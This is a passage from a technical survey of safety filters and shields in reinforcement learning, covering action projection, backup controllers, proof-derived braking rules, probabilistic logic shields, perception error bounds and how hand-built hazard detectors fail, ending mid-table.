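When a filter replaces the agent's action, the training data can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent proposes 4 m/s, the filter executes 1 m/s, and a good reward follows. If the data pair that reward with the proposed action, the update makes 4 m/s more likely. Pairing it with the executed action assigns the credit correctly, but that action didn't come from the agent's current policy, as on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume. Off-policy algorithms work better here because they can learn from actions chosen in some other way. A third option is to record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervenes.

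Projection can erase the gradient. Let the speed be any number u and the safe limit 3 m/s, so that the filter executes safe(u) = min(u, 3). Proposals of 3.1 and 10 m/s lead to the same speed and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing" and compare two ways of training with it:

- **The filter as part of the policy.** The algorithm differentiates through the filter. By the chain rule, the update contains the slope of safe(u), which is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. An agent that proposes 10 m/s gets no signal to propose less. If actions have several dimensions, the update loses only the part at right angles to the boundary, so a robot can learn to slide along a wall but not to stop pushing against it.
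- **The filter as part of the environment.** The algorithm treats the filter as one more unknown feature of the world. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each proposed action and has to discover from data that 3.1 and 10 m/s are worth the same.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy, so the choice affects only how well the agent learns. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, a common remedy is to subtract w · |u − safe(u)| from the reward, where w is a positive weight. This gives the agent a reason to lower proposed speeds that are above the limit, since a proposal of 10 m/s is penalized more than one of 3.1 m/s. With a similar correction, training through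 the filter matched or beat the corrected environment version in a range of environments.

### As an override

A backup controller is a form of replacement in which the substitute comes from a complete, trusted controller. Hamilton and colleagues write the rule as

u = u_agent if the predicted next state lies in S_h, and u = u_backup otherwise.

S_h is a set of states from which the system can still stay within its safety limits. It has to be smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash.

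Designers can define S_h by a formula. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance. At 100 metres, the limit is roughly 0.4 m/s. Designers can also let a program test each action by simulation. In the pendulum task, the filter works as follows:

1. Simulate the agent's action for one step. If the pendulum leans more than one radian, the backup controller takes over.
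2. Otherwise, simulate up to 100 further steps with the backup controller, which pushes against the lean.
3. If the pendulum passes the limit at any point, reject the agent's action and use the backup controller now.

With the simulation, designers don't have to work out S_h, but every step takes more computing time. The detector's output also depends on the quality of the backup controller, because a weak controller can't rescue the pendulum from some positions that a better one could.

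### Which filter works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, random replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three filters used the same set of safe states, so differences in the results come from how each filter handled unsafe actions.

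None of the filtered agents violated the safety limits, while the unfiltered agents kept doing so after their training had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened much less often than the other two. Penalising interventions gave the best results with both replacement and projection, and these agents beat the average of the unfiltered ones. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a random substitute is often an action the policy would rarely have chosen.

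With projection, small numerical errors could also leave the optimization problem without a solution, and an action at the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions for the next step. Masking was easy with separate actions such as "left" and "right". For continuous actions, the version tested required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, and it had mixed results on the quadrotor.

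Hamilton and colleagues also found that swapping in a backup action was better for training than making the smallest possible correction. They suggest this is because a backup controller intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore. The two studies agree, but both used small simulated control problems with accurate models. The record of zero violations depends on having an accurate model and on observation errors staying within known limits.

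### What happens when someone removes the filter?

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe training methods under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They therefore ran a more careful test, training 880 agents on the pendulum and on two- and three-dimensional docking, with and without a filter and with and without penalties. They used PPO and soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, with ten random seeds per setting. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

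Only some agents came to depend on the filter. On the pendulum, agents trained with PPO and a filter succeeded every time, whether the filter was on or off during testing and whether or not they had been penalized for interventions, as long as the training data recorded the actions they had proposed. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with a simulating filter and no penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. Adding a penalty for interventions narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73% with the filter on and 46% with it off. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty did about as well with the filter on (89%) as with it off (92%). Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed.

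However, an agent can succeed at its task and still be unsafe. The next table shows results in two-dimensional docking for agents trained with PPO and tested without a filter. Any filter used during training was based on the speed formula. The last two columns are averages per run.

| Training | Runs that ended in docking | Steps | Steps that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47% | 261 | 132 |
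| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 759 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 89% | 703 | 1.2 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as often without the filter as with it, so their success rate shows no dependence on it. Without the filter, however, they broke a speed limit on about two steps in three. The filter had corrected their speed during training, and going too fast had not reduced their reward. The penalty was mostly responsible for making agents safe on their own. The filter kept them safe during training and, in this task, raised the success rate from 68% to 89%.

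Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO, although in theory it should teach the agent what the filter does. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter on, but only 65 on average with it off. Krasowski and colleagues also advise against using this kind of record with on-policy algorithms.

More recent work has used filters and penalties together in order to remove the filter later. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. Their hazard rule is a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

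dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the robot may approach the boundary only at a speed proportional to its remaining distance. With α = 1 per second and h measured in metres, it may approach at 2 m/s from two metres away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. In simulation, the filter corrected each unsafe action by the smallest possible amount, and an extra reward term taught the policy to propose actions that needed no correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

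Yang and colleagues had practical reasons for deploying the humanoid without the filter. The robot has little computing time to spare at each step, and its noisy sensors measure its position less accurately than a simulator does. Without the filter, though, nothing blocks an unsafe action if the robot meets a situation that its training didn't cover.

### Training an agent to keep its filter

A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters only if someone intends to remove the filter. Several recent projects keep it and treat the policy and filter as one controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for this approach. If every action passes through the same filter during and after training, the policy and filter together can eventually perform as well as a policy trained to account for the safety constraints. The learning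 algorithm needs no information about the filter.

That result concerns performance at the end of training, not how quickly the agent learns. In practice, Krasowski and colleagues found large differences between agents with and without intervention penalties. The quality of the detector also still matters. They recommend making the set of actions that the filter accepts as close as possible to the set that is truly safe, because the agent can't explore actions the filter rejects.

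*FAITH* (2026) follows the same approach for high-dimensional systems. The task reward contains no safety term, so the policy never has to trade safety against reward. The policy adapts to the filter because every action passes through the filter before taking effect. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots in a competitive game that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Both projects use learned filters, but a hand-built filter would enter the training loop at the same place.

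In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents had to control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor while sending commands as rarely as possible. They sent commands more often without the backup controller and its penalty. The average time between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the quadrotor. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

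### Rules that stay and rules that fade

Designers can also keep a rule for only part of the training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle permanent and temporary rules with one formula. If the agent's choice violates a rule, the program replaces it with a random permitted action with probability

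Pₜ = p₀ · qᵗ.

For safety rules, p₀ and q are both 1, so the program always enforces them. For rules that only speed up learning, q is 0.8, and the probability of enforcing them falls to about 0.11 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 20. Zhang and colleagues describe this as handing control to the network as training proceeds, but in their printed algorithm t counts steps within an episode and resets when a new one begins.

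The fading rules were hints such as "move the paddle towards the ball" in the game Breakout. With that hint, the agent needed 32% less time to reach a given score. If the agent departs from such a hint late in training, it loses a few points at worst, and it may have found a better strategy.

Researchers tested a single permanent safety rule on a grid with walls, traps and a goal. The rule removes any move that leads into a neighbouring trap. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and falling into a trap gives −600 and ends the game. A 20-move route to the goal therefore earns about 80, and one fall cancels the reward from more than seven such runs. With the rule, the agent never entered a trap during training, and its early results were much better than those of ordinary deep Q-learning.

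Zhang and colleagues did not test the agent with the rule switched off, and the way it learns gives little reason to expect that it would stay out of the traps. Deep Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and trains it towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state. The agent's memory contains only the moves that it actually made, so it holds no example of the 600-point loss. The network's estimate for a forbidden move is a guess based on other moves and may be far too high. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the maximum includes forbidden moves, so a guess that is too high can also inflate the values of neighbouring cells. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the maximum to safe actions, which prevents the inflation but still doesn't teach the agent that traps are bad.

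An agent that will later run without its rule therefore needs another source of information about the hazard, such as a penalty for proposing a forbidden move. Hamilton and colleagues describe another option, which they hadn't yet tested. When the filter rejects an action, a program would estimate what would have happened and add that imagined result to the training data. The agent could then learn that it would lose 600 points in the trap without having to fall in. Designers can also check how often a filter still intervenes before removing it. In the docking experiment with the speed formula, the filter intervened 242 times per run for agents trained without a penalty and about once for agents trained with one.

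A permanent block can keep the agent from learning the best policy, because standard Q-learning is sure to find it only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The block is harmless if the action really is dangerous, but a false alarm can permanently cut off the best route. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, shows that a block can sometimes depend on how the agent arrived. Suppose a robot's motor may fail if it makes two right turns in a row. A rule against the second turn blocks "right" in a given cell only if the robot has just turned right, so the robot can still try every action there on other visits. Chen gives an exact condition for when the agent can still find the best policy under such rules, but checking it requires a known world without randomness. Such rules also don't help with lava, which is dangerous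 however the agent reaches it.

Designers can also write a rule into the policy's starting weights and let training revise it. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turn each "if" in a person's instructions into a unit of a neural network with the output

D = σ(α(w · x − c)),

where x is the observation, w selects the relevant number in it, c is the threshold, α sets how sharply the unit decides, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In their example, a cart has to balance a pole, and the instruction is to move left if the cart is right of centre. With the cart at position 2 and α = 1, D is σ(2) = 0.88, and the agent follows the instruction with a probability of about 88%. In a wildfire simulation, policies that untrained people specified in this way earned over 80% more reward than the baselines before any training,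 and over 60% more after it. That is useful advice for a beginner, but as a safety rule it would let the agent make the forbidden move about one time in eight.

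## How can hand-written safety rules work from camera images?

The braking and barrier rules in the previous section take distances and speeds as inputs, but a camera supplies neither. A small colour image of 240 by 320 pixels is a list of 230,400 brightness values. Nobody can write a braking rule directly from those numbers, so the perception step has to recover the positions of objects first.

### Positions without a trained network

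The easiest way is for the hazard rule to read object positions directly from the simulator, which stores them to draw the scene, while the agent learns from the images. This doesn't work on a real robot, which has no such record. According to Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, all earlier learning methods with formal safety guarantees relied on noiseless information like the simulator's.

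Template matching finds hazards directly in the image. In a 2D game where every ghost is the same drawing, a program can slide a small picture of the ghost across the screen and report where the pixels match. This fails if the ghost turns, changes size or is half hidden by a wall.

Colour rules cope better with changes of size and shape. In *Detect, Understand, Act*, Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues (2022) used them in Animal-AI, a set of 900 tests modelled on animal cognition experiments and set in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Food is a green sphere, ramps are pink, platforms are blue and lava is red. The program finds the pixels in each colour range, draws a box around each object and tracks the box's centre from frame to frame. It keeps an object that goes out of sight in memory for a set number of steps.

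The hazard rule works on the boxes and doesn't need distances in metres. The detector reports danger if the strip of image directly below the food contains anything red. On a flat floor, things closer to the camera appear lower in the picture, so red below the food usually means there is lava on the way to it.

The agent then picks one of nine ready-made behaviours, such as climbing a ramp or looking behind an object. Mitchener and colleagues let it pick at random in seven practice arenas. A program then compared the average result of each choice, counting both failed and successful attempts, and inferred a ranked list of rules. One rule sends the agent straight to the food if there is no lava around it and it isn't on a platform. A lower-ranked rule selects "avoid" if there is lava. People wrote the test for danger, but the agent learned how to respond to it from experience. The "avoid"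 behaviour is itself a network trained by trial and error in arenas where touching red ended the episode.

With this system, the agent passed 57% of the tests that involve avoiding red areas. The best of the 60 entries in the 2019 Animal-AI competition passed 50% of them, and the ten best averaged 19%. Across all tests, the agent scored 39.0%, compared with 43.7% for the best entry. It failed every test with objects that the colour rules couldn't detect, such as transparent walls and boxes. Mitchener and colleagues propose improving the detector next.

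### An object detector trained on pasted pictures

Hunt and colleagues used a small trained network for the perception step and kept the hazard rule hand-written, which makes their detector a hybrid. They call the method Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning, or VSRL. Training an object detector usually takes many labelled photographs. They needed one picture of each object that matters for safety and one picture of the background:

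1. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations. It knows where it put them, so nobody has to label anything.
2. The network trains on these pictures, with new ones for every batch.
3. For each type of object, the network outputs a map of the image at a quarter of its resolution. Each point on the map holds the probability that the centre of such an object is there. Two more outputs correct the rounding.
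4. The program reports an object wherever the probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point has a higher one.

All of this happens before the agent takes its first step. The detector locates only the objects that matter for safety, while the policy receives the whole image and can learn about the rest. In one of the test games, the agent collects Xs and has to avoid Os. The detector locates the agent and the Os, and the agent learns about the Xs from the reward.

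### A hazard rule derived from a proof

People make mistakes in hazard rules. A braking rule may, for example, ignore the distance that a car covers before the computer makes its next decision. Hunt and colleagues guard against such mistakes by deriving the rule from a machine-checked proof of the statement

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

"init" describes the permitted starting states, "ctrl" the permitted actions, "plant" the equations of motion and "safe" the condition that must always hold. The star means "repeated any number of times". The whole formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state and takes only permitted actions, it remains safe however long it runs.

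The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which works by induction. The proof needs a condition J that is true at the start, implies safety, and is still true after any permitted action and the motion that follows. For a car, J could be "there is enough room left to stop". If the car starts with enough room and every permitted action preserves J, it always has room to stop.

The restriction that "ctrl" places on actions then becomes the hazard rule. At each step, the program checks the agent's proposed action against this rule, using the detected positions. If the rule forbids the action, the program substitutes a random one that the rule allows. Hunt and colleagues prefer a random substitute because, with a fixed one, the agent couldn't distinguish the unsafe action from its replacement and would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one.

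### The braking rule

Their introductory example is a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle. Let d be the measured gap, e the largest possible error in that gap, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time until the next decision. The rule accepts an acceleration a if

2B(d − e) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

The formula covers the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates at a for the whole time T and then brakes as hard as it can. It travels vT + aT²/2 in the first phase and (v + aT)²/(2B) in the second. Adding the two distances and multiplying by 2B gives the right-hand side.

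With B = 4 m/s², T = 0.5 s and v = 10 m/s, a vehicle that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 5.25 m before the next decision and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs another 15.1 m to stop, for a total of 20.4 m.

| Proposed acceleration | Gap needed after subtracting e |
|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 20.4 m |
| Keep the same speed | 17.5 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 12.5 m |

If the measured gap is 19 m and the error is up to 1 m, the rule subtracts the error and uses 18 m. The vehicle may then keep its speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s².

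The value of e must cover the error in the gap, which can be larger than the error in either position. If the detector can misplace both the vehicle and the obstacle by half a metre, the gap can be wrong by a metre. In the printed example, Hunt and colleagues bound the perception error by half the amount they subtract, which fits this reading.

### Four assumptions and two theorems

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

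- **Perception.** The detector finds every object that matters for safety and places it within a known distance of its true position.
- **A safe start and a way out.** The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has another safe action available.
- **Motion.** The designers have a model of how the agent and the hazards move, and whatever really happens is among the outcomes the model allows.
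- **Control.** The designers' description of the agent's permitted choices, such as "brake if too close, otherwise do anything", covers what its actions really do.

Under these assumptions, Hunt and colleagues first prove that every state the agent visits is safe, from the first step of training onwards. Their second theorem is that if the learning algorithm would find the best policy without the filter, it finds the best safe policy with it. To prove this, they treat the filter as part of the world. Every safe policy earns the same reward in the filtered world as in the original one, and every policy in the filtered world behaves like some safe policy in the original. The best policy in the filtered world must therefore be the best safe policy in the original. The theorem gives no estimate of how long learning takes, and it applies only to algorithms that find the best policy, which is not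 guaranteed for PPO with a large network.

The perception assumption is the hardest to satisfy with a camera. Suppose e is 1 m and the detector measures a gap of 22 m. The rule subtracts 1 m and accepts an acceleration of 2 m/s², because the remaining 21 m exceeds the required 20.4 m. If the true gap is 21 m, the vehicle can still stop with about 60 cm to spare.

If the detector overestimates the gap by 3 m, so that the true gap is 19 m, the rule still receives 22 m and allows the same acceleration. Half a second later, the vehicle is 13.75 m from the obstacle and needs 15.1 m to stop. Even if every later measurement is perfect and the vehicle brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this vehicle because the measured gap was wrong.

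Designers can choose a larger e, but this causes more false alarms. Increasing e doesn't help when the detector misses an obstacle completely, because the rule then has no gap to check. With the cut-off at 0.5, the detector misses a real obstacle if the network gives that obstacle a probability of 0.49.

### Results in four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without VSRL in four simulated environments:

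- **XO** is the game with Xs and Os. Each X is worth +1, each O −1 and each step −0.01.
- **Cruise control** has a car that must follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding** has an agent that must reach a green circle, and touching a red one ends the episode.
- **Pointmesses** has an agent that earns reward for clearing up messes. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes take its place, so an agent can earn more by causing damage and then cleaning up.

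The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The safety filter barely reduced reward, and in cruise control the filtered agent earned nearly twice as much as the unfiltered one. But neither agent learned to do the task well in the last two environments, so those rewards are weak evidence of how much the filter would reduce a competent agent's reward.

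The zeros are impressive because the positions came from images rather than from the simulator. But every object had a constant size, and the images were so simple that Hunt and colleagues kept only the first few layers of their network. One picture is enough to learn a circle that always looks the same, but not to learn pedestrians, who differ in clothing, posture and size. Hunt and colleagues also left open what happens if someone deliberately alters the scene to fool the detector, and they name tools against such attacks as the next step.

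### Rules that accept uncertain detections

The cut-off at 0.5 throws information away. An obstacle with a probability of 0.51 counts as certain, and one with 0.49 doesn't exist. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, pass the probabilities on to the hazard rule instead. People still write the rule, but as a logic program that can calculate with uncertain facts. The program works out how likely each action is to be safe and adjusts the policy accordingly:

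π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

The denominator, Σ π(a | s) P(safe | s, a), is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to 1.

In their example, a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5. The perception network estimates a 0.8 probability of an obstacle ahead, and under the rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If we assume for simplicity that every other action is completely safe, the policy's average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64, and the probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64, or about 0.22.

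The adjustment raises the policy's average safety from 0.64 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that it never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the program's own probabilities. This guarantee is much weaker than VSRL's, because the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle about one time in five. They therefore add a training loss, −log P(safe), which pushes the policy towards safe actions. The program calculates the safety of every available action, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

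Yang and colleagues tested this on a game of collecting stars near fires, a version of Pacman and a car-racing game, using perception networks that were more than 99% accurate. With these imperfect sensors, their agents committed 51.3% fewer violations than plain PPO and 24.5% fewer than a version of VSRL that rounded the sensor values to 0 or 1. They conclude that rounding is harmful, but their agents also committed 25.7% fewer violations than VSRL with perfect sensors, where rounding changes nothing. Most of the advantage over VSRL therefore probably came from the way their agents learn.

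In the racing game, the VSRL agent committed 18% more violations than PPO, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass near the car, but the rule had no model of the car's inertia. The first theorem's assumption about motion therefore failed, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. The comparison also used a slightly different filter, which keeps drawing actions from the policy until the rule accepts one, whereas Hunt and colleagues substitute a random safe action.

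### Looking more than one step ahead

A rule about the next step misses dangers that take several steps to develop. Yang and colleagues tried extending theirs in Pacman, and the logic program grew very quickly:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of compiled program | Time per evaluation | Violations, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
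| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not measured |

The second step brought most of the benefit, and the fourth was too slow to use.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, keep the one-step rule and learn the rest. Their agent chooses whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". The safety of a manoeuvre m is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

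P(safe | s, m) = E[ Πₜ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) ].

Five steps that are each 95% safe make a manoeuvre that is only 77% safe. The agent can't calculate a manoeuvre's safety in advance without a model of the world, so it trains a network to estimate it. After each step, the training target is the rule's output for that step multiplied by the network's estimate for the rest of the manoeuvre. After the last step, the target is the rule's output alone.

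Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent has a 0.3 probability of sliding, which forces it to repeat its previous move. A one-step rule lets it drive up to a pedestrian because the next cell is still free, and it may then slide into the pedestrian's cell. Judging whole manoeuvres reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step method when the network learned alongside the policy, and by 98% when the network was trained beforehand. For that earlier training, the agent has to gather experience without the network's protection. Ascari and colleagues also assumed noise-free sensor readings, so their tests don't cover the problem of reading positions from images. Another extension, *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024),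 applies the one-step method to several agents that learn together.

### Measuring the perception error

VSRL needs a known bound on the perception error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from data with a technique called conformal prediction. The perception network returns a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. In the simplest version, the designers take images that the network hasn't trained on, where the true position is known, and record the score the network gives to that position. They then set a cut-off low enough for, say, 95% of the true positions to pass. In operation, the set contains every position that scores above the cut-off.

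The filter accepts an action only if the hazard rule accepts it for every state in the set. If the camera image is compatible with gaps of 18, 20 and 23 m, the braking rule has to hold at 18 m. A blurred image produces a larger set, which makes the filter more conservative, whereas VSRL subtracts the same e from every measurement.

In the test, a small simulated robot stood in for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorted camera images into 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The filter generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At the 95% setting, it also completed more runs than a filter that used only the network's best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets of states became so large that often no action was safe in every state, and the aircraft got stuck. This situation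 can be common with realistic perception, although VSRL's second assumption excludes it.

The 95% also applies to each image separately, so over 30 images the set misses the true state one or two times on average. It holds only if the images the agent sees in operation resemble those used to set the cut-off, and an agent that learns changes where it goes and so what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the filter running and repeating the calibration, but they haven't yet shown that this restores the guarantee.

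*VISION-SLS* (2026) also calibrates an error bound and uses it to plan the route. In a test world where perception accuracy varies by location, its controller detours through a region where it can locate itself well. In a driving comparison that used 64 laser range readings rather than camera images, the controller was safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. Its guarantee, like VSRL's, holds only if the error bound is valid.

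### When the motion is uncertain too

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions, including a model of motion, mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a model as seldom available in practice. Its method estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and accepts only behaviour that is safe enough under the worst values in those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges, which lets the agent do more and earn more reward.

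Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do something similar for rules derived from proofs, including a braking rule for trains. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers all permitted values, and the rule uses the bounds established so far. The braking that it can rely on is

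θ_min · B − φ_max.

Suppose the brakes nominally decelerate the train at 4 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.4 m/s². The rule then assumes a deceleration of only 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 = 2.8 m/s², so a train at 10 m/s needs 17.9 m to stop instead of 12.5 m. If measurements during the journey raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 13.5 m. Feng and colleagues require that new measurements only relax the rule, because if the rule tightened, a train could already be too close to stop. The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The rule still assumes that the train's position and speed are known exactly.

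In a cluttered kitchen, the cup a robot arm has to avoid in one task may be the cup it has to pick up in the next. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore treats every object except the current target as an obstacle. Its filter identifies the target from the internal activity of the network that controls the arm, and it locates all the objects again at every step because some of them move.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) reports that most safety filters for camera images still convert the image into a few readable quantities. The paper instead tests judging danger from the general-purpose features of large vision networks, and finds that this can work on real robots. These features don't correspond to positions or speeds, so a hand-written rule has no such quantities to refer to, and the test for danger has to be learned too.

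## How do hand-built detectors fail?

An error margin, such as the one Hunt and colleagues subtract from every measured gap, protects an agent whose detector measures a hazard's position slightly wrong. It doesn't help if the designers left out the hazard or wrote a rule that misrepresents how the world behaves. Detectors also fail when a hazard changes its appearance, when false alarms far outnumber real ones, or when training leads the agent to states the rules don't cover. The rules become harder to keep correct as their number grows.

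### Omitted hazards

In the version of Pommerman used for the 2018 competition, passages along the border turn into rigid walls at a certain time step, killing any agent standing there. None of the four rules in Skynet's ActionFilter covers these collapsing walls. The learned part of the agent couldn't compensate, because Gao and colleagues trained and tested Skynet only on the version without them.

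The omission also weakens the escape rule, because the filter's search for an escape route may end in a border cell that is about to become a wall. A fifth rule could forbid moves into border cells when a collapse is due, but the escape search would also need the collapse schedule. Gao and colleagues don't report how many games Skynet lost because of the omission.

Leaving the other dangers to trial and error, as Skynet's designers did, works only if those dangers occur in training. Even then, the agent may learn something that works only in the training world. This happened in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on pictures that kept the game's objects but removed the background, including the river. These agents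 scored between 7,939 and 8,160 points, slightly more than the 7,849 of an agent that saw the full picture, so no one could have told from the scores that a hazard was missing.

When the river changed to a straight channel of constant width, the scores of the agents that couldn't see the banks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932 points, while the agent that saw the full picture still scored 6,689. The agents that couldn't see the banks had learned the course of the original river by playing, and that knowledge was useless on the new one.

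One remedy is to give the agent the designers' list of objects as well as the raw image. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that agents given both were more robust than agents given only raw pixels, and needed less experience to learn. Unlike a filter that uses only the list, an agent that also sees the image has a chance to learn about a hazard the designers forgot.

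### Wrong assumptions about a known hazard

Skynet's filter had rules about bombs, but they assumed that bombs stay put, which is false when an agent kicks one. Suppose a bomb is four cells from the agent, rolls towards it at one cell per step, and will explode in two steps with flames that reach two cells. The filter calculates the flames' reach from the bomb's present position, finds that they stop two cells short of the agent, and lets it stay. But the bomb is two cells away when it explodes, and the agent dies. The same assumption causes false alarms behind the bomb, in cells that will be out of the flames' reach when it explodes.

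Gao and colleagues knew about this simplification and expected the agent to be stronger with a full version of the rules, which would calculate where a moving bomb will be when it explodes. The full version would still miss some bombs, because an agent sees only four cells in each direction and another player can kick a bomb in from outside that area.

Designers can also make wrong assumptions about people. In 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the system's design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. Designers could build the same assumption into a reinforcement learning agent's hazard rule, although Uber's system was not a reinforcement learning system. A rule to brake for anything in the vehicle's path avoids this assumption, but the perception step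 still has to detect the pedestrian.

Designers who derive a rule from a proof, as Hunt and colleagues do, at least have to write down how they expect the hazard to move, so others can check that description against the real world. Designers can't learn from the proof itself that bombs roll or that people cross the road anywhere.

### Hazards that change their appearance

Atari games are convenient for studying detectors that depend on colour, such as the red-cell rule, because researchers can change a game's colours without changing its rules.

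*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents programs that list the objects in Atari games. One of its two methods is hand-written and searches the image for known colours in expected places. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, and the program tells them apart because only the paddle stays between the white lines that mark the edges of the court.

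A detector that finds hazards by their colours works as long as those colours stay the same. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes them by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting all ten to zero turns every car black. A detector searching for the original colours would miss the black cars, and the chicken would walk into traffic.

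A network that learns from pixels can fail in the same way. A PPO agent trained on ordinary Freeway scored 31.4 there and 24.6 with black cars. Black cars did not make the game harder, since an agent trained with them scored 32.7. Human players also scored higher with black cars (29.3) than with coloured ones (21.7), though only a handful of people were tested. In Riverraid, Blüml and colleagues tried three new colour schemes in 2025, and two of them cut the pixel agent's score from 7,849 to below 500.

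They also measured how much it helps to give the agent objects instead of pixels. The next table shows results for PPO agents trained only on the original games, averaged over the middle half of 30 games. In the changed version of Boxing, the two boxers have new colours. In the changed version of Pong, the opponent looks the same but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.

| What the agent receives | Boxing | Boxing, new colours | Pong | Pong, lazy opponent |
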